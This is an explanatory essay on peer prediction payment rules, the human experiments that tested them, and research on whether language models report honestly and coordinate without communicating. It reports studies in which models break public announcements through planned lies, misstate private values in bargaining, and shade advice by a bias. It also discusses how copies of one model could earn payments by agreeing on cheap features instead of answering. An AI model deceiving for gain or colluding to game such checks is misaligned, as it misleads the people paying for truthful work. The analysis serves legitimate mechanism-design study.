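The two rules differ when the correlation is negative. Suppose two players each draw one ball, without replacement, from a bag with two balls marked x and two marked y. A player who draws x leaves fewer x's for the peer, so their signals differ with probability 2/3. Signals from two separate bags would differ with probability 1/2. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, truthful players would lose 1/6 on average, and they would gain 1/6 if exactly one of them inverted their reports. Correlated agreement here scores different reports as agreement, so truthful players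 gain 1/6. The designer only has to know the direction of the correlation. It cannot be negative in the numerical example, because the players observe the same state independently and with the same accuracy.

The generalisation matters more when there are more than two signals. If graders use a scale from 1 to 5, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 should find it more likely than usual that the peer chose a 1 or a 2. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, graders could then earn more by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. The rule requires every pair of different grades to be negatively correlated. In 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that this held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Correlated agreement already counts neighbouring grades as agreeing, so graders gain nothing by merging them.

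### Why truth cannot be beaten

Shnayder and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A rule is *strongly truthful* if two truthful players expect to earn more than they would with any other pair of strategies, except that both relabeling the signals in the same way may pay equally well. A rule is *informed truthful* if no pair of strategies pays more than truth and every pair in which at least one player ignores the signal pays strictly less. The second guarantee is weaker, but it still prevents players from doing as well without looking at the task, which is a buyer's main worry.

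Under correlated agreement, truthful reporting achieves the highest possible expected payment. The expected payment is a sum over all pairs of signals, in which each entry of the delta matrix is multiplied by the score of the reports that the players send after seeing that pair. Each score is either 0 or 1, so the sum is largest when it includes all the positive entries and none of the negative ones. In the numerical example, this maximum is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. Truthful players achieve it because the designer set the score to 1 wherever the entry was positive.

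If one player reports x whatever they see, the score depends only on the peer's report, so it multiplies every entry in a column by the same number. Each column sums to zero, so the expected payment is zero. Randomised strategies are averages of deterministic ones, so they cannot do better than the best deterministic strategy.

Correlated agreement is therefore informed truthful for every distribution of signals. With two positively correlated signals, it is also strongly truthful. Each player has four deterministic strategies, so there are 16 pairs. Players earn 0.125 if both are truthful or both invert, −0.125 if one is truthful and the other inverts, and 0 in the remaining 12 pairs, where at least one strategy is constant. With more than two signals, strong truthfulness can fail. For example, if "ape" and "monkey" are positively correlated with the same set of answers, correlated agreement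 treats them as interchangeable, and a player who writes "ape" for both loses nothing.

Both rules escape Jurca and Faltings's result about better-paid lying equilibria because they also use reports on other tasks.

### Similar tasks and hidden roles

These guarantees assume that the tasks look alike before the players receive their signals. Suppose instead that each task comes with a remark that both players can read, and that the remark makes state B 90% likely on half of the tasks and 10% likely on the other half. If a player sees y on a task where B is likely, there is a 41% chance that a truthful peer will report y on that task, but the peer reports y on 55% of all tasks. The player should therefore report x, even though the payment rule and the accuracy of the signals are the same as before.

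The designer can fix this by taking the penalty tasks from the same half as the bonus task. Truthful peers report y on 35% of the tasks where B is likely, and 0.41 is more than 0.35, so honesty is again the best reply. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that the tasks are similar, which they find reasonable when students grade anonymous answers to one homework problem. They leave open what to do when some tasks are visibly harder and workers can choose to put less effort into those.

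The proofs also assume that players cannot coordinate different reports on different tasks. A player who knows the roles of the tasks can exploit a peer who always says x by saying x on the bonus task and y on the penalty task, for a guaranteed payment of 1. Drawing the roles after the players report does not always prevent such strategies. Suppose both players answer all three tasks in the same order, and both report x on the first and y on the second and third. Their reports on the bonus task always match. Their reports on the penalty tasks match only if these are the second and third, which happens a third of the time. Each player earns 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 on average without using any signal, more than five times as much as truthful players earn.

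Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by shuffling the tasks separately for each player. They prove that, with the tasks shuffled, varying the strategy from task to task earns the same on average as using one mixed strategy throughout. The shuffling is easy to overlook in an experiment with language models, where it is natural to send both players the same numbered list.

### Players who care about more than the average

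The guarantees so far concern expected payments, and they hold for players' expected utility only if utility is a linear function of the payment. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) give two common cases where it isn't: workers who receive a bonus only above a certain score, and students who care about their letter grade. They ask for a stronger guarantee called stochastic dominance, which requires that when the peer is truthful, honesty gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as every other strategy does. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones, whatever their attitude to risk.

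Correlated agreement in its usual form does not meet this standard. In their counterexample, both players answer the same two tasks, and each task serves once as the bonus task and once as a penalty task. With the probabilities of the numerical example, two truthful players score 1 about 19% of the time, −1 about 7% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.125. A player who always says x scores 0 every time. A player who weighs losses three times as heavily as equal gains would therefore prefer to always say x, even though the peer is truthful.

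With three separate tasks, honesty is safer against a truthful peer. An honest player earns 1 with probability 0.31 and −1 with probability 0.19, while a player who gives a constant answer gets each with probability 0.25. But if the peer always says x, an honest player earns 1 or −1 with probability 0.25 each, and a player who also says x gets 0 for certain. Both strategies then average 0, so a player who dislikes risk strictly prefers always saying x. This breaks the tie that made the constant profile a weak equilibrium, and honesty is again better for such a player only if they are sure enough that the peer is truthful. If losses count double and the alternative to a truthful peer is one who always says x, they must be at least 57% sure.

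One remedy is to pay by lottery, which Miller and colleagues had already suggested for risk-averse players. The designer converts scores of −1, 0 and 1 into probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 of winning a fixed prize. Truthful players then win with probability 0.5625, and players who give a constant answer win with probability 0.5. Because players either win the prize or get nothing, everyone who wants it prefers the higher probability. However, the lottery adds noise. Zhang and colleagues measure how strongly a score responds to effort relative to its random variation, and a single lottery over many tasks lowers this measure considerably. Holding a separate lottery for each group of tasks recovers part of the loss.

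Their other remedy, *enforced agreement*, suits binary games particularly well. The designer decides in advance how many x's and y's a player's reports must contain. If a player reports too many x's, the designer changes randomly chosen ones to y. The designer then pays for simple agreement with the peer, so a player gains nothing by overusing one answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule meets the stronger standard whenever two signals are positively correlated. If the peer always says x, the player's score is the same whatever they report, because the designer has fixed the number of x's, so risk gives the player no reason to prefer a constant answer.

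It is unclear which of these cases describes a language model, since the models Mikaelson and colleagues tested differed in how cautious they were. A cautious model that gave constant answers under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule might still have understood the payments.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

The subtraction removes agreement that is the same on every task, but not agreement on a feature that varies from task to task, even if the feature has nothing to do with the question. Such a feature is a *cheap signal* if all players can see it without doing the task. Besides essay length, Shnayder and colleagues mention the colour of an image's top-left pixel.

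Gao and colleagues analyze the case where all players see the same signal, which requires little effort to observe, is unrelated to the object's quality, and takes each of its values equally often. If the signal has two values, players who report it always match on the bonus task and match half the time across the penalty tasks. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, four times as much as truthful players earn in the numerical example. No noisy binary signal can earn truthful players as much as 0.5 under this rule.

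The feature doesn't need to divide the tasks evenly. If it is present in a fraction *f* of them, reporting it earns 2*f*(1 − *f*), which exceeds 0.125 once *f* is above about 0.07. Two graders who flagged the 7% of essays with an unusual font would earn slightly more than two who read the essays and reported honestly. Now suppose a player's peer either reports truthfully or reports an easily observed feature that splits the tasks evenly. Honesty earns 0.125 if the peer is honest, reporting the feature earns 0.5 if the peer does the same, and mismatched strategies earn 0. The player must therefore be at least 80% sure that the peer is honest for honesty to be the best choice, which is about as demanding as the requirement under output agreement.

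No rule based on reports alone can distinguish such a feature from the signal the buyer wants, so a designer must know something about the setting to be safe. For correlated agreement, Shnayder and colleagues give the condition that the positive entries in the intended signal's delta matrix must add up to more than those of any alternative. A noisy judgement about a difficult question is unlikely to meet this condition when an obvious feature is available.

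If the buyer can have a trusted person check some of the tasks, Gao and colleagues recommend dropping peer comparison altogether. The buyer scores the checked reports against the trusted ones and pays a flat amount for the rest. This can make honesty each player's best choice whatever the others do. Combining checks with peer prediction can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but they prove that, under natural conditions, doing so takes at least as many checks. The flat payment gives players no reason to match each other's reports, so the checks only have to reward honesty enough to justify the effort.

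Crowd workers can now paste a task into a chatbot and report its answer, which makes low-effort signals a practical problem. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this case. The buyer also asks a language model to label the tasks, then compares each bonus task only with penalty tasks that received the same label. This is the same repair used for dissimilar tasks, with the model's label in place of the visible remark. If the buyer's labels matched the low-effort signal perfectly, workers who reported that signal would agree as often on different tasks as on the same task, so they would earn nothing.

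In practice the match is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on data in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. They drew separate answers from the models and measured how correlated two sets of answers remained after accounting for a third. Like the delta matrix, the measure uses differences between joint and product probabilities, but it sums their absolute values. Two sets from the same model scored between 0.23 and 0.26, while sets from different models scored between 0.06 and 0.20. Two sets from GPT-4 scored 0.26, compared with 0.23 for two human labellers. In a second dataset, on hateful comments, all the correlations between models were below 0.09, and answers from the same model were not consistently the most alike.

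The adjustment still helped catch simulated cheats. In the chatbot comparisons, when cheats copied GPT-4's answers, the adjusted score ranked a genuine worker above a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement. All five models are far behind those of late 2026, so the exact figures may no longer hold. The underlying difficulty does not depend on those figures, because two sets of answers from one model come from the same training and so share many mistakes.

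Copies of one model are vulnerable to superficial signals in a way that two strangers are not. If each copy reads the same passage and reports its own judgement, both may respond in the same direction to the passage's length, its tone or the order of the options. They don't need a plan or any understanding of the payment rule to do so. Their shared response varies from passage to passage, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays for it in full. A high score would then show that the copies react alike, which the experimenter already had reason to expect, but not that they answered the question.

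Handing out the signals avoids this only if the rest of the prompt contains nothing the players could use to coordinate. Suppose both players' prompts include the same number, character's name or short story, which changes from task to task. With a number, two copies could report x when it is odd and y when it is even, and earn 0.5 each. They would have to arrive at the same convention without communicating, which is easier for copies than for unrelated players. An experimenter can remove the opportunity by wording every task identically apart from the private signal and by shuffling the task order separately for each player.

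## What human subjects did

*Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao and colleagues, was the first controlled experiment to test which equilibrium people play in a peer prediction game. Players mostly moved towards constant answers when those paid best. When constant answers paid badly, players still didn't settle on truthful answers.

### The candy game

The players were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They read a story about children who go trick-or-treating at a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B, but the children don't know which. Each child secretly receives one sweet, either M&M's or gummy bears. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got and pays them according to a table. The sweets are the private signals, with M&M's as x and gummy bears as y, and the probabilities are the same as in the numerical example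 above.

The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to each other, but the screen showed the payment table and a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each player earned $1.00 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. Before playing, people went through an 11-page tutorial and had three attempts to score at least 80% on a quiz. Of those who tried the quiz, 79% passed. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games. The analysis excludes 37 of these games because a player lost their connection.

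### The payment tables

In treatments 1 and 2, subjects played in groups of three, and the computer compared each player's claim with that of another player picked at random.

| Player claims | Other player claims | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's | M&M's | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| M&M's | Gummy bears | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | M&M's | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | Gummy bears | 1.20 | 1.50 |

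Treatment 2 is output agreement with rescaled payments. Each player gets a fixed 0.10 per round, plus 1.40 for a match. The rescaling doesn't change any player's best reply, so the equilibria above still hold. Honest players expect 0.10 + 1.40 × 0.63 = 0.98 per round, while players who all give the same constant answer get 1.50. In treatment 1, honest players expect 0.91, while players get 1.20 each if they all always claim gummy bears and 1.50 each if they all always claim M&M's.

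Treatments 3 and 4 had groups of four, and a player's payment depended on how many of the other three claimed M&M's. Gao and colleagues took the idea from Jurca and Faltings, whose mechanism pays most for agreeing with all but one of the other players.

| Others claiming M&M's | Treatment 3: claim M&M's | Treatment 3: claim gummy bears | Treatment 4: claim M&M's | Treatment 4: claim gummy bears |
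|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Under treatment 3, a unanimous constant answer is no longer an equilibrium. If everybody claims M&M's, each player gets 0.80 and could get 0.90 by switching. But there is still an uninformative equilibrium in which three players always name one sweet and get 1.50 each, while the fourth always names the other and gets 0.90, about as much as honest players expect (0.91). Under treatment 4, unanimous constant answers are equilibria but pay only 0.15, while honesty pays 0.50.

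A fifth group of 411 people received a flat 0.90 per round. They played alone and saw nobody else's claims.

### Inferring strategies from reports

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, but an experimenter sees only signals and reports. A player who receives M&M's and reports M&M's may be honest or may report M&M's whatever the signal. If the same player later reports differently, that could be a mistake, a test of another strategy or a lasting change of strategy.

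Gao and colleagues handled this with a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model in which an unobserved state changes over time and affects what the researcher observes. Here each state is a strategy (*p*, *q*), where *p* and *q* are, as before, the chances of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and after receiving gummy bears. In every round a player reports according to their current state, then keeps it or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The researchers did not specify the strategies in advance. They estimated the strategies, the share of players starting with each one and the switching probabilities by making the observed reports as likely as possible, and repeated the fit from 100,000 random starting points to avoid settling on a poor solution. Four states fit best in every treatment under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers then used the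 fitted model to work out each player's most likely sequence of strategies.

The four states in treatment 1 were (1.00, 0.99), almost exactly "always M&M's"; (0.99, 0.04), honesty; (0.13, 0.09), roughly "always gummy bears"; and (0.82, 0.45), a mixture. Players rarely changed state, staying in one for at least ten rounds on average. No state in the four peer prediction treatments came close to the inverted strategy, even though inverting was an equilibrium in treatments 2 and 3. Inversion did appear among the flat-pay players, at (0.16, 0.96), but they lost no money by it. This pattern gives some support to Dasgupta and Ghosh's view that players would not naturally coordinate on inversion.

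The model treats the members of a group as unconnected, so it can't represent one player reacting to another. Gao and colleagues therefore also used a simpler test. They looked for a point, at least five rounds before the end, after which every report in the game fitted a single equilibrium. The results were almost identical to the model's.

### Where the games ended

| | Honest players' expected reward | Players' actual average reward | Games ending on a constant answer | Games ending on truth |
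|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Treatment 2 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Treatment 3 | 0.91 | 0.87 | Under 5%, all split three to one | None |
| Treatment 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | Under 2% | None |

In treatment 1, 8% of games began on the M&M's equilibrium and about 46% ended there. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to claiming it. If players had chosen independently, about 30% of groups would have ended with all three members claiming M&M's, so the observed 46% suggests that players adjusted to one another. Many games in each treatment ended on no equilibrium.

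The share of games in the truthful equilibrium understates how honest individual players were, because one dishonest player is enough to keep a whole group out of it. About 15% of players in treatment 1, 20% in treatment 3 and 16% in treatment 4 were honest throughout, compared with two thirds of the flat-pay players. If the flat-pay players were grouped at random, about 30% of groups of three and 20% of groups of four would be entirely honest. These are fairer benchmarks than 100%, but the peer prediction treatments still fall far short of them.

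Treatments 3 and 4 seem to have failed for different reasons. In treatment 3, the payments favored honesty when the other players were honest. With three honest peers, a player holding gummy bears would earn 0.91 on average by admitting it and 0.74 by claiming M&M's. But more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, (0.54, 0.42). Gao and colleagues think these players may have been exploring at random because they couldn't decide what to do with a complicated table. Reporting at random is also an equilibrium in this treatment, and 11% of games appeared to reach it.

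In treatment 4, the payment table gave people little reason to be honest. With three honest peers, a player holding gummy bears could expect 0.39 for telling the truth and 0.37 for claiming M&M's. If one of those peers always claimed M&M's, claiming M&M's paid more, at 0.59 against 0.51 for the truth. By the end, 26% of players were always claiming M&M's, so most groups of four would have contained at least one. The treatment shows that a low payment for unanimity can keep groups away from it. It is weaker evidence that people ignore a truthful equilibrium that pays better, because one player who always claimed M&M's was enough to make honesty pay less than claiming M&M's.

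### Why the likelier sweet became the constant answer

Gao and colleagues designed treatment 2 so that always reporting M&M's and always reporting gummy bears could both pay 1.50, hoping players would struggle to coordinate on one of them. At first players did struggle, and 32% started out honest, twice the share in treatment 1. But nearly all of those who later gave up honesty switched to always reporting gummy bears.

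The two sweets differed only in that 55% of the draws were gummy bears. In an honest group, a player sees both of the others claim gummy bears in 36.5% of rounds and both claim M&M's in 26.5%, so the on-screen history gives players some evidence about which sweet to claim every round. Some players wrote in the exit survey that they had deliberately settled on gummy bears once they realised others were more likely to receive them.

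The payments also favour claiming gummy bears. Against honest peers, a player who ignores their sweet and always claims gummy bears expects 0.87, while one who always claims M&M's expects 0.73. Honest players also switch more easily to claiming gummy bears, because to stay honest they need to be 85% confident that their peer is honest when they hold M&M's, but only 75% when they hold gummy bears, as worked out above.

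Waggoner and Chen's theorem also selects gummy bears as the answer. Uncertainty about which constant answer to choose helped keep players honest in the early rounds, but twenty rounds of visible history gave them time to resolve it, which a one-shot game would not.

### What the flat-pay comparison can show

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. Their comparison is weakened because the flat-pay players differed from the others in more than payment. They also played alone, with nobody to coordinate with and no history of other people's claims. A flat-pay group of three that could see one another's claims would have separated the effect of payment from the effect of having partners, but Gao and colleagues chose solitary play because they thought it closest to how buyers use flat fees. They also ran the treatments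 one after another, using early results to design later ones, so the groups took part at different times.

The story was meant to make lying feel acceptable. Mechanical Turk workers often expect a requester to reject or punish wrong answers, so the instructions emphasized that the sweets were secret, that the clown could not check and that a child could claim either one. They used the phrase "making a claim" and avoided words like "lying". This makes the game a cleaner test of the payments' effect, but a poorer guide to how people answer a survey that asks them to be truthful. Even so, two thirds of the players on flat pay reported honestly throughout.

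Lehmann also objects that honesty took no effort. Players only had to repeat what was on the screen, so those on a flat fee had no work to skip, whereas a real labeller would. Lehmann thinks the set-up made the payments unusually easy to exploit, because the instructions showed the possible earnings and the players had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest shuffling the players into new groups every round.

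These objections limit how far the experiment's results apply to paying real labellers. They matter less for a language model whose prompt contains its signal, because reporting that signal takes the model no effort either.

### When everybody sees the same thing

Truth can be a focal point for people who are paid for agreeing. In *Truth by Consensus*, Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024) showed 120 students one side of a coin and asked each to report heads or tails privately. Everybody in a group saw the same image and knew that the others did too, so there were no private signals and the game was not peer prediction.

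In the first part, a student in a group of 15 earned $6 for being in the majority in all 16 trials and $1 otherwise. The students would have earned just as much if they had all reported heads every time, or all reported the opposite of what they saw. But the majority report was true in every trial, and 82% of the students never made a false report. In the candy game, honest reporting couldn't pay as much as always agreeing, because honest players often hold different sweets and lose money when they do.

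In the second part, each student also had a label, heads or tails, and earned $6 if the majority reported that label and $1 if it didn't. In half of the trials, most or all of the group had a label that didn't match the coin, so most of them would earn more if the majority report was false. In those trials, the majority report was true only 27% of the time in groups of three and 16% in groups of 15.

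The third part lowered the prize for a matching label to $5 and added $1 for siding with the majority. When most students gained from lying, false reports rose from 62% to 74%, and the majority report was true only 13% of the time in groups of three and never in groups of 15. When most students gained from telling the truth, false reports fell from about 17% to 4%. The students had not yet seen any results from the second part, but extra practice could explain some of the change. The small reward for agreement seems to have pushed students further toward whichever answer they expected from the majority. Camera and colleagues had to create that expectation with labels and outside stakes, while the payment table and the more common candy were enough to create it in the candy game.

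### When honesty has a cost

Peer-based payments have done better where people had a reason to misreport under a flat fee. Roth and Rigol (2016), in *Paying for the Truth*, asked farmers in India to report on their neighbours and told them the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. Farmers who earned nothing for accuracy lied in favour of family and friends. Others were paid based on either a later check of their reports or a comparison with other farmers' reports. Both payment rules made the reports more accurate, by a similar amount.

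The peer-based rule was the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a relative of peer prediction that also asks people to predict what others will report. From a statistical model of their data, Roth and Rigol conclude that the farmers did best by answering truthfully. Differences between the two studies partly reconcile this result with the candy game. Gao and colleagues' flat-pay players were already mostly honest, so payments that invited strategic play had more room to reduce honesty than to increase it. The farmers' reports were biased to begin with. Their payment rule was also more complicated, which may have made a profitable constant answer harder to spot.

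Lehmann describes an online trial of *peer betting*, in which people bet on how others will answer. Participants had to say which of two boxes of marbles was the true one. They could draw a marble from the true box as a clue, but only after doing an extra unpaid task. People betting on their peers did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people betting on the true answer. The additional clues improved accuracy. The instructions explained the rewards in full and did not suggest that honesty was best. A very similar scheme had no effect on truthfulness in a separate study, and Lehmann does not explain the difference.

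Some encouraging results come from designs that leave little room for a constant answer. In a forecasting experiment that Lehmann reviews, Karger and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 1,284 online respondents into three groups. One group earned a flat fee, one was scored against the real outcomes, and one was rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a separate team of proven forecasters. The third group's answers were more accurate than those of the flat-fee group and about as good as those of the group scored against real outcomes. But the proven forecasters were also scored against real outcomes, so the people predicting them could reasonably assume that their "peers" were trying to be right. This setup resembles Dasgupta and Ghosh's trusted reporter and provides little evidence about games in which all the players depend on one another.

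Lehmann judges the field's evidence on these payment rules "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Subjects in several of the experiments barely did better than guessing, so there was little accuracy for an incentive to improve. Many others learned only that honesty would pay best, not how the payment worked. Lehmann argues that a payment rule should have to beat simply asking people, since a buyer would otherwise do that and it often works well.

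### No direct test of the Dasgupta–Ghosh game

No published experiment appears to have given people private binary signals, paid them under the Dasgupta–Ghosh or correlated agreement mechanism, and recorded which equilibrium they reached. In treatment 4 of the candy game, as under those mechanisms, constant answers pay less than honesty. But its unanimous equilibria are strict, while under Dasgupta–Ghosh a player who deviates alone from a constant profile loses nothing. Dasgupta–Ghosh payments also favour honesty whenever the peer is more likely to be honest than to invert, which was not true of treatment 4. The failure of treatment 4 is therefore a reason not to assume that people will find the best-paid equilibrium, but it does not predict which equilibrium they would reach under Dasgupta–Ghosh.

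Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, used correlated agreement payments with people. One group of online workers made forecasts for a reward that combined correlated agreement with scoring against the outcome. As Lehmann points out, the researchers compared the workers' reports with averages from an earlier forecasting tournament that rewarded entrants for accuracy. The workers were not playing against one another, so they could not have reached an uninformative equilibrium together. In every group, their forecasts were also worse on average than random guesses.

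The evidence is slightly better for a related rule, the Peer Truth Serum, which also uses reports from many tasks and pays more for a match on a rare answer. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum*, tested it on people, including students who graded one another's work in a real class. According to Lehmann, it improved the quality of the grades slightly but significantly, and a later trial with online workers had a similar result. It is unclear how well the participants in either trial understood the rule. Also in 2016, Shnayder and colleagues knew of no systematic study of peer prediction in large online courses, one of the settings theorists had designed these rules for.

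In *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2015) tested whether people can work out the best reply under rules of this kind. Their rule divides the reward for a match by how common that answer is on other tasks, whereas Dasgupta–Ghosh subtracts chance agreement. With the probabilities of the candy game and a base reward of 1, honest players would average about 1.25, and players who all gave the same answer every time would get 1. They also describe a version that adds and subtracts instead of dividing, much like Dasgupta–Ghosh, but they did not test it on people.

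In one experiment, 223 online workers advised a fictional student, Sam, who had graded an essay A or B. They had to decide whether Sam would earn the most by reporting the grade truthfully, assuming that everybody else was honest. Some workers saw a reversed version of the payment rule, with penalties in place of rewards, under which lying was best.

| | Correct when honesty paid best | Correct when lying paid best |
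|---|---|---|
| Dividing by how common the answer is | 80% | 53% |
| An earlier, more complicated rule | 50% | 59% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The 80% probably overstates how well people understood the simpler rule, because 47% of those who saw it reversed still recommended honesty. Some workers may have recommended honesty whatever the payments were. If Kamble and colleagues had shown only the version that rewards honesty, they could not have told those workers apart from the ones who had worked out the best reply.

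## Honesty and coordination in language models

No published experiment appears to have given language models private binary signals, described output agreement, Dasgupta–Ghosh or correlated agreement payments to them, and recorded their reports. Any prediction therefore has to draw on what researchers have measured in other games, namely how truthful models are when a false report would earn a higher payoff and how well they match one another without communicating.

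### The closest experiments

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), several different models judge the output of another model. Each judge has a binary private signal, which it may or may not report truthfully, and a payment rule scores its reports against those of the other judges. An online learning algorithm then uses the scores to adjust how the judges report. The paper's proof that this process converges to a truthful equilibrium depends on the learning algorithm, and it is still unclear what a model would report if it only read the payment rule.

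The same gap exists in the work of Qiu and colleagues, whose rule rewards a model when its answer helps another model predict the remaining answers. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, but the proof doesn't establish which equilibrium a model would pick from a description of the game.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 code review items. Liu combined their votes using several versions of the Bayesian Truth Serum, a peer prediction payment rule that also asks each respondent to predict the others' answers, but made no payments. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. Liu attributes this partly to the models' shared training data, which correlates their errors, and partly to the models not being "strategic agents". The second explanation is too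 sweeping, since some models respond closely to stated payoffs in other games.

### Truthfulness under a conflict of interest

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel described a now-standard game about biased advice. A sender sees a number, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to pick the true number, while the sender wants the receiver to overshoot it by a fixed amount, called the bias. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. Each player loses the squared distance between the receiver's pick and the pick that player wanted.

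Complete openness is not an equilibrium here, because the sender would exaggerate to a receiver who believed every message. With a bias of 0.12, a sender who sees 0.30 wants the receiver to pick 0.42, and so would say 0.42. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26, and the receiver picks the middle of that interval, which is 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who sees 0.26 wants a pick of 0.38 and is indifferent, since both picks are 0.25 away from it. Senders who see any other number prefer to name the correct interval. A smaller bias allows more intervals, so the sender can reveal more information.

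*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) put eight language models in the sender's place. Four were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four were newer models that reason at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The prompt stated the number, the bias and the payoffs. Across nearly 40,000 messages, the study measured how much of the uncertainty about the number each message removed, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

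| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the message format in 16% of its calls. Human senders also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, though they reveal less as the conflict of interest grows.

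The messages revealed a lot, but they usually weren't truthful. The models usually stated the true number plus the bias, so a sender who saw 0.30 would say 0.42. Because all the messages were off by the same amount, a receiver who noticed could subtract it. The strategy resembles inversion in the binary game, which a receiver who notices can also undo. But a player in the binary game can't exaggerate slightly, because it has only two possible reports and must either report the signal or misreport it outright.

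The models also probably gave up no payoff by being open. The receiver was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to each model's messages, so it corrected for the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.12² ≈ 0.014 by revealing everything and about 0.050 by naming only the interval. Openness was therefore the better choice. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show what the models would do when vagueness earns a higher payoff.

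The experiment shows that a model can fail to look for a strategic plan even when it is able to carry one out. When the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the newer models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, whereas the older models almost never did. Without the hint, even the newer models never adopted the equilibrium, and telling them to maximise their own payoff changed almost nothing.

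### Lying for gain

Other games give less reason to expect honesty. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three leading models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. This order let the researchers tell a planned lie from a later change of plan.

Most of the broken announcements were planned lies. In the conditions with the most deception, the model's private plan already included the deviation more than 90% of the time. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was above 96% in Diners and El Farol. In the usual version of Diners, people who split a restaurant bill are each tempted to order something expensive. In the usual version of El Farol, people want to visit a bar only if it won't be crowded, so announcing a visit may keep others away.

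The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the rate of lying is not a fixed property of a model. In groups of different models, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. This led to payoff gaps of up to five points, which appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

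The bargaining game of Zaman and colleagues is closer to peer prediction, because its players reported a private value. Models misstated this value until a penalty made lying a sure loss. Together, the two studies are strong evidence against assuming that a model will report its signal truthfully regardless of the incentives.

In both studies, though, a false announcement or valuation could change what the other side did next. In a one-shot peer prediction game, the players report at the same time, so a false report misleads only the buyer, and a player gains from it only by matching the peer more often. Whether models misreport for this gain depends on how they approach matching.

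### Matching without communication

Game theorists call the general problem *tacit coordination*: players want to make the same choice but can't talk. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The models answered under three instructions:

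- **Pick:** choose any option and earn the points shown on it.
- **Guess:** guess which option another language model picked, and earn the points if the guess is right.
- **Coordinate:** choose an option, and both players earn the points if they choose the same one.

The *coordination index* is the chance that two randomly drawn players gave the same answer. Aharon and colleagues multiply it by the number of options, so random choice would give 1 and, with five options, full agreement would give 5. They asked each model each question 90 times, using three random orders of the options.

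| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

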